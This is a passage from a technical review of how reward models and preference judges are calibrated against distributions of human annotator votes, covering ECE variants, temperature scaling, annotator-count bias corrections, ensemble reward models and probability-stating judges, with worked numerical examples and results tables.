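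Temperature scaling removes almost 80% of the ECE but only about 15% of the distance, because ECE depends on averages over bins, while the distance depends on each item. Dividing all the raw scores by one constant can lower the model's confidence until it matches the accuracy on average. It can't change which answer the model picks or how it ranks the three answers, so accuracy and the order score stay the same. With two responses, temperature scaling changes only the calibration error. Resolution stays the same because pairs with the same p̂ still share a prediction after scaling, and pairs with different p̂ still have different ones.

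After scaling, RoBERTa's average confidence must lie within about 0.03 of its accuracy of 0.74. The annotators' average majority share is 0.75, as the ECE of the exact distribution implies. The model is therefore about as confident on average as it should be, and the remaining distance of 0.22 comes from errors on individual items. Scaling made some of these errors worse because it lowered confidence everywhere, including on items where high confidence was justified. Baan and colleagues found fewer items with very large errors after scaling, but also fewer on which the model was almost exactly right.

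They built two classifiers from human votes to show a realistic best case. Each used the vote shares in a sample of 20 of the 100 votes as its prediction. The two classifiers' error distributions were nearly identical, with a KL divergence of 0.004. The divergence between RoBERTa's error distribution and that of the first human classifier was 0.688 before scaling and 0.611 after. The human classifiers have a slight advantage because the 100 votes used for scoring include the 20 behind each prediction, but that overlap can't account for a gap this large.

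Baan and colleagues propose replacing ECE with the distance between the model's predicted distribution and the distribution of human votes. They describe this distance as a proper scoring rule, but in practice that holds only when each item has many votes. With a single vote per item, the overconfident prediction scores better, as it did earlier with absolute error.

### Scoring against a randomly drawn annotator

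Changing the labels is enough to fix the 0.25. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) keep ECE but draw each item's label at random from its annotators' votes, then average the results over 100 repetitions. A pick with a confidence of 0.6 then counts as correct in 60% of draws if 60% of annotators chose it, so the exact distribution no longer looks underconfident. They argue that the measure is practical because it captures the overconfidence a user sees when comparing a prediction with one person's answer.

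A simulation by Tao and colleagues shows how far the two versions of ECE can differ. The simulated points fall in three clusters. In two of them the label is certain. In the middle one, 70% of annotators choose label 1 and 30% choose label 2, so the majority label is always 1. Tao and colleagues used majority labels both to train a small neural network and to calibrate it afterwards.

| Method | ECE on majority labels | ECE on sampled labels |
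|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

All three methods improved the first score and worsened the second. Temperature scaling fitted a constant of 0.62, which makes predictions more extreme, because every majority label in the middle cluster is label 1 and more confidence fits those labels better. If the clusters are equally large, a model that is certain of label 1 there mispredicts 30% of the votes on a third of the points, which gives an ECE of 10%, close to the result for all three methods.

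On ChaosNLI, Tao and colleagues calibrated a larger version of RoBERTa on half of 3,113 items and tested it on the other half. Class-wise ECE measures calibration for all three answers, not only the top one.

| Calibration method | Labels used to calibrate | ECE on sampled labels | Class-wise ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.79% | 18.61% | 0.650 |
| Temperature scaling | Majority | 10.55% | 7.30% | 0.537 |
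| Temperature scaling | All votes | 3.22% | 4.62% | 0.520 |
| Temperature scaling | One vote per item | 2.82% | 4.60% | 0.519 |
| Isotonic regression | All votes | 2.65% | 6.24% | 0.549 |
| Dirichlet calibration | All votes | 2.57% | 2.03% | 0.510 |

The choice of labels mattered much more than the method. One vote per item worked as well as all 100, as expected from the earlier result that the two have the same expected cross-entropy.

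The isotonic regression row shows that a method can have a lower calibration error but a worse Brier score. Isotonic regression replaces the model's confidence in its top answer with the average share of annotators who chose top answers given similar confidence. Its ECE is a quarter of the ECE for temperature scaling on majority labels, but its Brier score is worse. Part of the reason is that it fits only the top answer's probability, as the high class-wise ECE suggests. This would not be a problem with two responses, because one probability determines the other.

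The paper describes its Brier score as the squared distance from the soft labels, but the values look too high for that. Kohli reports 0.113 on the same dataset for a smaller model trained on majority labels with temperature scaling. The paper's values are closer to what scoring against sampled single votes would give. Scoring that way would add the same amount to every row and leave the order unchanged.

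The other problem is that even a perfect model would have an ECE above zero on sampled labels. Suppose a bin holds 100 items, each with a prediction and a true share of 0.7. In a single draw, the share of matching votes will typically differ from 0.7 by about 0.04. ECE takes the absolute value of that gap, so averaging over 100 draws doesn't cancel the errors. With about 1,550 test items spread over ten bins, a perfect model would have an ECE of roughly 3%. The best methods in the table may therefore be close to perfectly calibrated by this measure, and the differences between them may mean little.

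Comparing average confidence with the average observed share in each bin avoids this extra noise. Kohli does this for each of the three answers and calls the result distributional ECE. Label smoothing, in the third row, spreads 30% of each majority label's weight evenly over all the answers before training, so it adds the same uncertainty to every item. Entropy correlation measures how well the model's uncertainty tracks the annotators' disagreement from item to item.

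| Training | ECE on majority labels | Distributional ECE | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.036 | 0.090 | 0.487 |
| Majority labels, then temperature scaling | 0.038 | 0.083 | 0.491 |
| Label smoothing | 0.099 | 0.050 | 0.460 |
| Soft labels | 0.098 | 0.031 | 0.643 |

The methods rank in nearly opposite orders under the two versions of ECE. Label smoothing almost halved distributional ECE but did not make the model any better at identifying which items people disagree on. Temperature scaling improved both measures slightly, and training on the votes themselves improved both much more.

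### How well calibrated are reward models?

Thies and colleagues used RewardBench 2 to measure the calibration of the Bradley-Terry reward models on its leaderboard. They left out the Ties domain, which allows several correct answers. For every other prompt, they converted the rewards of the four responses into probabilities with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. A response with reward r gets probability exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all four responses. (The paper's appendix omits the exponentials, probably by mistake, since negative rewards could then produce negative probabilities.) They then pooled all the probabilities, sorted them into ten bins and compared each bin's average probability with the fraction of its responses that were correct.

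The benchmark's hard labels mark one response out of four as correct and don't record people's votes. A Bradley-Terry model trained on human choices estimates what fraction of people prefer a response, and a response that 70% of people prefer need not be correct 70% of the time. A low ECE on this test therefore shows that a reward model's confidence is a good guide to correctness, but not that its probabilities match preference fractions.

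Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. The correlation was strongest for the overall leaderboard score. Among the domains, it was strongest for focus and safety and weakest for math and precise instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest this is because quality is more gradual in focus and safety, whereas one small error invalidates a proof. The correlation may also be partly automatic. If a model is nearly certain of every pick, its ECE on this test is half its error rate, so among such models a more accurate one will always look better calibrated. At the other extreme, a model that gave all four responses the same reward would predict 0.25 each time and have an ECE of zero.

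Good calibration on pairs wouldn't show how well a model does with four responses. Thies and colleagues give an example with three items in which the six possible rankings are equally common, so every pair splits evenly. Their hypothetical model gives a probability of 1/3 to the ranking 1 > 2 > 3, 1/3 to its reverse, and 1/12 to each of the others. It correctly predicts 0.5 on every pair, but it also predicts that item 2 is the favourite of one person in six, when it is the favourite of one in three. Halpern and colleagues' criterion has the same limit, since an ensemble could match the split on every pair and still wrongly predict which response most people would choose from a larger set.

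*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 5.18% for a reward model on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The model scores a response using the probabilities that a language model assigns to the digits 1 to 9, rather than a single reward. A second training method, region flooding tuning, also uses labels that mark each response as bad, normal or good, and pushes the scores towards 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 accordingly. All three models in the table have 32 billion parameters.

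| Model | Accuracy in the calibration test | ECE | Accuracy on RewardBench pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, the untrained starting point | 69.56% | 26.72% | |
| Ordinal model | 81.04% | 10.62% | 91.3% |
| Ordinal model with region flooding tuning | 90.90% | 5.18% | 88.9% |

The researchers computed this ECE on the three quality levels, with labels that GPT-4o and human reviewers had verified. It measures whether the model is right about a single response's quality, and doesn't use comparisons between responses or preference fractions. The test also favours the tuned model, because it learned from quality labels that came mostly from GPT-4o. That model's accuracy on pairs fell by 2.4 points while its ECE halved. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* leaves RewardBench out of one of its overall averages because of known data contamination, meaning that models may have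 seen the test data in training.

Zhang and colleagues' results on MultiPref allow a rough check of calibration against human votes, because they scored accuracy against every annotator's label. Their Bradley-Terry model trained on aggregated labels had an average confidence about 10 points higher than its accuracy. For the model trained on all labels, the two were almost equal, although overconfidence in some bins could still cancel out underconfidence in others, and ties may affect both figures. Yet this second model was worse than guessing at identifying the pairs that annotators disagreed on.

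## How do the number and choice of annotators change the scores?

Test sets contain only the observed share p̄, not the preference fraction p. Scoring against p̄ instead of p worsens the Brier score and regret by the same expected amount for every model, so comparisons between models remain fair. For majority accuracy and absolute distance, the expected change can differ between models, so comparisons may not be fair.

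### What a few votes add to the Brier score

Suppose n randomly drawn annotators vote on a pair. On average p̄ equals p, and its variance is p(1 − p)/n. The gap between the prediction and the observed share is the sum of the model's own error, p̂ − p, and the panel's error, p − p̄. If we square this sum and average over all possible panels, the cross term disappears, because the prediction doesn't depend on who voted. This leaves

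Expected (p̂ − p̄)² = (p̂ − p)² + p(1 − p)/n

Halpern and colleagues prove this for their ensembles and note that even a perfect ensemble's score would include the extra term. For a 60/40 pair, the extra term is 0.24 with one vote, 0.06 with four and 0.024 with ten. The table applies the formula to the earlier four-pair example.

| Votes per pair | A | B | C | Exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.098 | 0.048 | 0.099 | 0.036 |
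| 10 | 0.076 | 0.027 | 0.077 | 0.014 |
| Whole population | 0.062 | 0.0125 | 0.063 | 0 |

The differences between the models' scores are the same in every row, but their ratios change. A's true Brier score is five times B's, but with four votes it appears only twice as high. Percentage improvements therefore look smaller on test sets with few votes. The lowest squared error on soft labels in *Judging with Confidence* is 0.076, with ten votes per pair, and sampling could account for up to 0.025 of that.

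With at least two votes per pair, developers can estimate the extra term and subtract it. The estimate for one pair is

p̄(1 − p̄)/(n − 1)

The divisor is n − 1 because p̄(1 − p̄) is too low on average, by a factor of (n − 1)/n. With four votes, the estimate is 0.083 for a 2–2 split, 0.0625 for a 3–1 split and zero for a unanimous vote. On a 60/40 pair, these estimates average exactly 0.06. The corrected score for a single pair can be negative, so only the average over many pairs is useful. With one vote, the formula gives 0/0, so the score can't be corrected.

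The correction assumes that the model hasn't seen the test votes. A model that had memorised them would have a measured error of zero and a true expected error of p(1 − p)/n. The correction also assumes that the annotators are a sample from a larger population. If the ten reward models in PersonalLLM are the whole population of interest, p̄ equals p and there is nothing to subtract.

An unbiased comparison can still be noisy. Suppose annotators split 60/40 on every pair, and one model predicts 0.6 while another predicts 0.7. Their true scores then differ by 0.01. With four votes on each of 500 pairs, the measured difference has a standard deviation of about 0.002. Only the total number of votes matters in this example, so 2,000 pairs with one vote each would give the same precision.

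Halpern and colleagues also bound how much the measured error of any ensemble can differ from its expected value. Their bound shrinks as the number of pairs grows and doesn't depend on the number of votes per pair. It is very loose, even for reward functions far simpler than a language model. For eight reward functions from a class with a VC dimension of 10 (a measure of how many patterns of choices the class can fit), the 263,256 pairs of PersonalLLM give a bound of about 0.55, more than twice the highest Brier score that always predicting 0.5 can give.

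### Regret and cross-entropy

Estimated regret is the share of annotators who reject the model's pick, minus min(p̄, 1 − p̄). The share is correct on average, but the minimum is too low on average because a small panel is often more lopsided than the population. In an evenly split population, min(p, 1 − p) is 0.5, but the average estimate from panels of four is 0.31. For a pair with a 60/40 split, the average estimate is 0.30 instead of 0.40, so a model that picks the response the majority prefers has an average estimated regret of 0.10 when its true regret is 0.

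KL divergence has a similar bias because the entropy estimated from a small panel's votes tends to be too low. With two responses, the bias is roughly 1/(2n). Cross-entropy on soft labels has no bias because it is linear in p̄. The table shows the upward bias in each score for a 60/40 pair.

| Score | 1 vote | 4 votes | 10 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.024 |
| Regret | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
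| KL divergence | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Cross-entropy on soft labels | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each bias is the same for every model, but only the Brier score's can be corrected exactly. An exact correction for regret would need a formula whose average is min(p, 1 − p). For a fixed n, the average of any formula based on the votes is a polynomial in p, and no polynomial can equal min(p, 1 − p), which has a sharp corner at 0.5. The difference in regret between two models is still easy to estimate, because it equals the difference in how often annotators disagree with the models' picks.

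Small panels also lower the floor for hard predictions. On a 60/40 pair with four votes, a reward function that picks the population's favourite has an expected squared error of 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.22. The floor calculated from the votes averages only 0.12, because it assumes that the reward function always picks the panel's majority choice. Halpern and colleagues calculate their floor from observed fractions, which makes the floor harder for their ensembles to beat.

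### Why majority accuracy has no fixed correction

As the earlier figures imply, the majority of three annotators goes against the population on 35% of 60/40 pairs, and the majority of five on 32%. A model that picks correctly loses accuracy whenever this happens, and a model that picks wrongly gains it. The error therefore isn't the same for every model and can change their order:

| Votes per pair | A | B | C |
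|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.775 | 0.675 | 0.575 |
| 3 | 0.817 | 0.669 | 0.581 |
| 5 | 0.839 | 0.657 | 0.593 |
| 11 | 0.877 | 0.623 | 0.627 |
| 25 | 0.923 | 0.577 | 0.673 |
| Whole population | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

With odd-sized panels, which can't tie, B has the higher expected accuracy up to nine votes, and C has it from eleven. A wrong pick lowers expected accuracy on a pair by 2q − 1, where q is the probability that the panel's majority matches the population's. With one vote, this penalty equals the population's margin, so mistakes on close pairs count for little, as they do in regret. As the panel grows, the penalty approaches 1 for every pair that isn't evenly split, so mistakes come closer to counting equally.

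### Absolute distance

Baan and colleagues call their distance, which is |p̂ − p̄| for two responses, a proper scoring rule, citing the statistical literature. Their appendix shows that the distance is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It is therefore a sound measure of error when p is known, but absolute error on single votes favours overconfident predictions, as shown earlier.

On a single vote, the expected distance is

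p(1 − p̂) + (1 − p)p̂ = p + p̂(1 − 2p)

This is a straight line in p̂, so its lowest point is always at one end. If p is above 0.5, the best prediction is 1, and if p is below 0.5, it is 0. With more votes, the best prediction is the median of p̄, which can differ from p:

| Votes per pair | Best prediction when p = 0.6 | Best prediction when p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1 |
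| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

With four votes per pair, as in MultiPref, a model minimizes its expected distance from the observed vote share by predicting an even split on 60/40 pairs and unanimity on 90/10 pairs. On a 90/10 pair, the expected distance is 0.10 for a prediction of 1 and 0.13 for the exact prediction of 0.9. The difference is much smaller on a 60/40 pair, where the expected distance is 0.202 for a prediction of 0.5 and 0.207 for the exact prediction of 0.6.

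Baan and colleagues' claim is therefore false for sampled votes, but this barely affects their experiment. With 100 votes per item, the median is within 0.01 of p when there are two possible answers. With the three possible answers in their experiment, even an exact model would have an average distance of about 0.04, well below RoBERTa's 0.22 after temperature scaling. They also say that the distance needs several annotations per item and that researchers don't yet know how many are enough.

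### How many annotators are enough?

To test this for training labels, Kohli built soft labels from random subsets of 3 to 100 of the ChaosNLI annotators, trained a language model on each version, and scored it against all 100 votes on other items. The table gives averages over 25 runs, with the percentage of the total improvement over majority-label training in brackets.

| Annotators per training item | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
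|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 0.232 | 0.482 |
| 3 | 0.154 (81%) | 0.569 (51%) |
| 5 | 0.149 (85%) | 0.588 (62%) |
| 10 | 0.144 (91%) | 0.608 (74%) |
| 20 | 0.140 (94%) | 0.633 (89%) |
| 50 | 0.137 (98%) | 0.648 (98%) |
| 100 | 0.135 (100%) | 0.652 (100%) |

KL divergence has nearly stopped changing by ten annotators, while entropy correlation takes 20 to 50 to settle. According to Kohli, this is because KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular answer, which is easy to estimate from a few votes. Entropy also depends on the smaller shares, which take more votes to estimate.

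The same pattern appeared on DICES-990, a set of 990 conversations, each judged safe or unsafe by at least 58 people. Because it has two labels, it is closer to preference data. Three annotators gave 90% of the improvement in KL divergence but only 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation. Kohli calls this result exploratory because the two experiments differ in several other ways.

These figures don't show how many votes a test set needs, since Kohli scored every model against all the available annotators, but another of Kohli's results is more useful for that. The entropy of three votes has a correlation of 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, rising to 0.74 with ten votes and 0.85 with 20. Even a model that predicted the 100-vote entropy of every item exactly would have a correlation of only 0.44 on a test set with three votes per item, so scores for detecting disagreement can be low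 because the test set has too few votes.

Kohli also trained the models on 80 annotators and scored them against the other 20, which shows the bias in KL divergence. The soft-label model's KL divergence rose from 0.136 in the main experiment to 0.171, and the best label-smoothing model's rose from about 0.18 to 0.212. With three answers and n votes, the bias is roughly 1/n, so going from 100 votes to 20 should add about 0.04. Both models' divergences rose by slightly less than that, and the soft-label model's stayed lower.

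### A noise floor with five labels

Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, estimated how much of measured error comes from having too few votes. They used Instagram comments that five crowdworkers had each rated as not cyberbullying or as mild, moderate or severe cyberbullying. They kept 9,553 comments that at least three workers considered cyberbullying and that had a single most common severity level. All five workers chose the same level for only 4.1% of these comments.

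The researchers trained several models to predict the severity level. They measured accuracy with macro-F1, which compares the models' picks with the majority label and gives equal weight to each severity level. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors for the three levels. The last column shows the Brier score after calibration with a 12-parameter formula, which they fitted to the annotators' votes on other comments.

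| Training labels | Macro-F1 | Brier score | Brier score after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.685 | 0.294 | 0.144 |
| Majority, with label smoothing | 0.690 | 0.271 | 0.143 |
| Majority, softened towards nearby levels | 0.695 | 0.167 | 0.143 |
| Distribution of votes | 0.696 | 0.155 | 0.137 |

The macro-F1 scores differ by about 0.01, while the highest Brier score is almost twice the lowest. Most of the difference in Brier score comes from overconfidence, and calibration removes nearly all of it. Fitting the formula to one vote per comment worked as well as fitting it to five.

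Even a model that knew exactly how the whole pool of annotators would vote couldn't perfectly predict five sampled labels. Bisharat and colleagues put such a model's Brier score at 0.069, both from a formula and from a simulation that redraws five labels from each comment's observed label shares. Calibrating the majority-trained model therefore closes 67% of the gap between its uncalibrated score of 0.294 and the 0.069 minimum.

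The true floor is probably higher, because both methods treat the observed shares as the true ones, and small panels make opinion look less divided than it is. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n in the formula raises the floor from 0.069 to about 0.086, and calibration then closes 72% of the gap. The shares are also noisier for some comments, which have only three or four severity labels because the researchers left out votes for "not cyberbullying".

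The models' Brier scores were worst on unanimous comments, at 0.32 to 0.34, and best on those that split 3–2, at 0.06 to 0.07. Bisharat and colleagues explain that models trained on soft labels are rarely confident enough when annotators agree. But some unanimous votes occur by chance. If 60% of people would call a comment mild and 40% moderate, a model that predicts exactly those proportions has a Brier score of zero when five votes split 3–2 in favour of mild, but 0.32 when all five are for mild. Grouping test items by their observed votes can therefore make a model that predicts the exact proportions look underconfident.

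### Who votes

More votes make p̄ a better estimate of opinion among the kind of people who voted, but these may not be the people whose preferences matter. Suppose 70% of experts and 50% of crowdworkers prefer the first response, and one model predicts 0.7 while another predicts 0.5. The first model's expected squared error is 0.04 lower than the second's on expert votes and 0.04 higher on crowdworker votes, however many votes the developers collect.

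In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled each pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the two groups on the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other. The groups gave different labels, counting ties as a label, on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha used only these pairs because the two experts disagreed on about half of all pairs. Over the whole dataset, the share of opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for resolving such splits.

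These figures don't prove that experts and crowdworkers have different preferences. Suppose both groups come from one population in which 80% prefer the first response. Two people then both prefer the first response with probability 0.64 and the second with probability 0.04. When two such pairs are each unanimous, they choose opposite winners 11% of the time, slightly more than the 9.2% Jha found. A fair test would compare Jha's figure with the rate for random pairs of annotators, ignoring who is an expert, but Jha doesn't report that rate.

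Jha also ranked the six language models that wrote the responses by how often each group preferred them, and the rankings were identical. The same was true of six other models in MT-Bench, where the benchmark's authors and recruited experts had judged the same responses.

Jha warns against reading much into this, because six models leave few chances for two to swap places. Changing the group moved a model's win rate by about 1.9 percentage points (one standard deviation), and two adjacent models were only 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates that changing the group would move at least one model 28% of the time on a leaderboard of six, 86% on one of ten and almost 100% on one of twenty. These estimates are rough, and the one for six models is too low to fit with the 38% chance Jha gives the two closest models of swapping.

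Two groups of annotators can rank language models identically and still produce very different scores for a reward model, because their disagreements can cancel out in a language model's win rate without cancelling out in the reward model's accuracy. Suppose experts prefer language model X's response on one pair and Y's on another, while crowdworkers prefer the opposite in both cases. X's win rate is 50% with both groups, but a reward model that agrees with the experts on both pairs has an accuracy of 100% on their labels and 0% on the crowdworkers' labels.

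Jha suggests that the choice of annotators also affects reward-model training but doesn't test this. The closest evidence comes from three language models that judged pairs from MultiPref. The table shows how often each model agreed with the two groups' majority labels.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
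| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

All three judges agreed more with crowdworkers than with experts, by 4 to 7 points. This gap may reflect a real difference between the groups, or the experts' labels may be noisier. The two lower-scoring judges swap places depending on the group, but this is weaker evidence of a difference because their scores are within a point of each other each time and Jha scored each judge on a somewhat different set of pairs.

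Bisharat and colleagues found a similar pattern on EPIC, a dataset of texts that men and women labelled as ironic or not. The two groups used the "ironic" label about equally often (32% and 30% of texts), but their majorities differed on 26% of texts. A model trained on majority labels had a Brier score of 0.283 against the men's votes and 0.318 against the women's. Bisharat and colleagues caution that sampling may explain part of this gap, since a group with fewer or more divided votes has a higher noise floor. Subtracting p̄(1 − p̄)/(n − 1) from each group's score would largely remove that part. The correction also works with the two votes per group in MultiPref, so developers can score a reward model separately for experts and crowdworkers.

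## What have experiments on preference distributions found?

In the main experiments so far, models trained to predict how people's preferences split have mostly come closer to the observed shares than the baselines. But some of those baselines are easy to beat, and many of the labels come from language models.

### Fitting each reward model to the remaining error

Halpern and colleagues look for a small ensemble of reward functions whose votes match the annotators' split on every pair. They prove that finding a perfect one is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with known preference fractions, so a fast method that always works almost certainly doesn't exist. For a prompt with m responses, some ensemble of m(m − 1)/2 + 1 functions (46 for ten responses) matches every fraction exactly, but the proof doesn't give a practical way to find it.

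They therefore use forward stagewise additive modeling, a standard heuristic that adds one model at a time:

1. Train a reward model on the observed fractions, using squared error.
2. On each pair, compute the ensemble's remaining error, e = p̄ − p̂, where p̂ is the weighted share of members that prefer the first response.
3. Train a new reward model on these errors and leave the earlier ones unchanged.
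4. Choose new weights for all the members to minimise squared error on the training data, then return to step 2.

In step 3, the new model minimises (e − s)², where s is the logistic function of its score difference. This looks like a strange target, because e can be negative and s can't. If the ensemble is already right about a pair, e is 0, and an s close to 0 would mean a strong preference for the second response. The problem disappears if the order of the responses is arbitrary. Swapping them turns e into −e and s into 1 − s, and averaged over both orders the loss is lowest when

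s = 0.5 + e

A pair that the ensemble already predicts correctly therefore pulls the new model towards indifference. (Halpern and colleagues write that the errors can exceed 1, but the difference between two shares can't.)

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the first response and the ensemble has one member, which votes for it. Then p̂ is 1 and e is −0.4, so the target for the next model is 0.1, a clear preference for the second response. If the new model learns this, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce the split exactly. But the weights are the same for every pair, so these two models can predict only 0, 0.4, 0.6 or 1. Eight models with suitable weights can predict up to 256 values.

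The members don't have to correspond to real groups of people. If annotators split evenly on each of two pairs, the fractions don't show whether the same half preferred the first response in both. Infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same fractions, and Halpern and colleagues accept any mixture that fits them.

They trained an ensemble of eight models for each of the four datasets, with one pass through the data per model. All the models started from versions of Llama-3-8B. For Reddit TL;DR, which has only 729 training prompts, that version had already been through RLHF. They then measured squared error against the observed fractions on prompts not used in training.

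### What it takes to beat the floor

Halpern and colleagues report that ensembles of only two to four models have lower error than the best possible hard predictions, which always pick the majority's choice, and that the gains level off at around six models. They show the errors only in a chart. In its caption they claim the result for all four datasets, but in the text they claim it only "in many cases".

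No trained model picks the majority's choice every time, so beating the floor sounds impressive. But the floor is high when annotators are closely divided, and on such data a model that knows nothing can beat it. If a share s of annotators sides with the majority on a pair, a prediction of 0.5 has a squared error of (s − 0.5)² and the ideal vote has one of (1 − s)². The difference is

(s − 0.5)² − (1 − s)² = s − 0.75

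Always predicting 0.5 therefore beats the floor whenever the average majority share is below 75%. An ensemble of any reward function and its exact opposite, weighted equally, always predicts 0.5.

The table applies the formula to the average majority shares that Halpern and colleagues report. These averages also limit the floor, which must lie between u² and u/2 when the average minority share is u.

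| Dataset | Average majority share | Possible range of the floor | Error of always predicting 0.5, relative to the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 63% | 0.14 to 0.19 | 0.12 lower |
| HelpSteer2 | 74% | 0.07 to 0.13 | 0.01 lower |
| PersonalLLM | 76% | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.01 higher |
| Reddit TL;DR | 84% | 0.03 to 0.08 | 0.09 higher |

The averages cover whole datasets, so those for the test prompts may differ slightly, and MultiPref's average is probably too low because of ties. Even so, beating the floor is weak evidence on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It is much stronger evidence on Reddit TL;DR, where an ensemble has to pick the majority's side on most of the lopsided pairs to come close to the floor.

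A more basic problem is that the floor applies only to a reward whose output counts as a vote. Halpern and colleagues write that "no single deterministic model can match" the ensembles' result, but this holds only for votes. One Bradley-Terry model that predicted 0.6 on every 60/40 pair would match it.

### Why Halpern and colleagues count votes

They use votes because they expect a policy to depend mainly on how its reward ranks the responses. A reward that is slightly higher for A should then produce a policy that nearly always gives A.

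An appendix makes this more precise. RLHF usually penalises a policy for moving away from the model it started as, and a constant β sets the strength of the penalty. If training finds the best possible policy, the probability that it gives A, when it gives one of A and B, is the logistic function of

(r_A − r_B)/β + ln(π(A)/π(B))

where π(A) and π(B) are the starting model's probabilities for the two responses. As β approaches zero, the reward difference dominates and the policy always gives the response with the higher reward.

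When 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B, the Bradley-Terry score difference is 0.41. If the starting model is equally likely to give either response, the policy with β = 0.1 gives A 98% of the time, which is close to a majority vote. With β = 1, it gives A 60% of the time, so a single reward reproduces the annotators' split. If the starting model is instead 100 times as likely to give B as A, the policy gives A only 37% of the time, even with β = 0.1.

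Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that they could have defined calibration with these probabilities. They chose votes because using the probabilities would make calibration depend on the starting model and complicate the proofs. This choice is reasonable for a study of policies trained with a weak penalty, but it doesn't show that an ensemble predicts disagreement better than a single reward model.

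A soft baseline would test this without more training. Halpern and colleagues already trained the first member of each ensemble to predict the observed fractions, so they would only have to score its probabilities before turning them into votes.

If this single model did as well as the full ensemble, most of the improvement would come from allowing predictions between 0 and 1. If the ensemble did better, it would probably be because it can represent preferences that one set of scores can't. For example, three reward functions with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 reproduce the earlier population with three rankings, which no Bradley-Terry model can fit. Another useful baseline would be an ensemble of ordinarily trained models with different random seeds, to measure what the residual fitting adds.

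Even if the soft model had the better Brier score, the ensemble would have a use that the single model lacks, because each member can be used to train a separate policy. A system could then show answers from several policies, let users choose a policy, or pick one at random for each request.

### Do the members of an ensemble differ?

An ensemble is only useful in this way if its members have different preferences. To check, Halpern and colleagues generated 100 responses to each of 50 new prompts and had every reward model rank them. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, where 0 means two rankings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. They conclude that the models are distinct, and the rankings were most similar on Reddit TL;DR.

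Low correlations between the rankings of an ensemble's reward models are ambiguous, because a badly trained model also produces rankings unrelated to the others'. They suggest real differences in preference only if the individual models also help the ensemble predict the votes.

The researchers also list the responses that the first five models rank highest for a few hand-picked prompts. For a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, the third model ranks a single plain sentence highest, while the other four favour careful answers of one to three sentences that emphasise different things. For a question about the most difficult sport, the first and fifth models seem to rank the same response highest. The responses differ mostly in tone, length and emphasis, which fits the finding that verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement.

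### Training judges to state a probability

A preference model can also be a language model that reads both responses and writes down a probability. *Judging with Confidence* trains two small language models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to act as such judges. It compares two ways to spend a budget of 50,000 labels:

| | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 5,000 | 50,000 |
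| Labels per prompt | 10 | 1 |
| What the judge learns from | The observed fraction, written as text | A score for the probability it states |

In supervised training, the judge learns to reproduce the fraction as text. The loss doesn't directly account for the distance between numbers, so if the right answer is 0.6, it doesn't necessarily penalize 0.7 less than 0.1.

In reinforcement learning, the judge outputs a probability p̂ and gets a reward that depends on a single vote y. The Brier reward is 1 − (p̂ − y)². On a 60/40 pair, an output of 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.76, and an output of 0.95 gives 0.64. The logarithmic reward is the negative of the cross-entropy on that vote. An answer without a readable number gets the worst possible reward.

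Gemini 2.5 Flash, rather than people, supplied both the training and test labels, playing one of seven personas each time. An "everyday user" cast about 40% of the training votes, and the other six personas cast about 10% each. One persona prefers concise answers and another prefers depth, so the researchers built some of the disagreement into the instructions. The experiment tests whether a judge can learn a known mixture of preferences, but real annotators may disagree in less predictable ways.

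### Which judge is best depends on the score

The researchers tested the judges on 1,000 prompts with ten votes each. The table gives the main results for Gemma-2-9B. The untrained baselines get a probability either from the number the judge writes or from its internal probabilities for the answers "A" and "B". Temperature scaling adjusts these internal probabilities.

| Method | Squared error on soft labels | Agreement with majority | ECE on majority labels | Squared error on majority labels |
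|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | 0.126 | 0.777 | 0.118 | 0.162 |
| Written number, after reasoning | 0.107 | 0.789 | 0.087 | 0.145 |
| Internal probabilities | 0.116 | 0.807 | 0.129 | 0.142 |
| Internal probabilities, temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.807 | 0.083 | 0.122 |
| Supervised training | 0.097 | 0.831 | 0.097 | 0.126 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.871 | 0.088 | 0.095 |
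| Reinforcement learning, log reward | 0.093 | 0.855 | 0.114 | 0.117 |

Temperature scaling cuts the squared error on soft labels from 0.116 to 0.084 and leaves agreement at 0.807. Supervised training raises agreement to 0.831, but its squared error is higher than temperature scaling's, at 0.097, which contradicts the researchers' claim that their methods beat all the baselines on every metric. The supervised judge therefore suits developers who need only a choice, while temperature scaling suits those who need to know how divided people are, and it requires far less computation.

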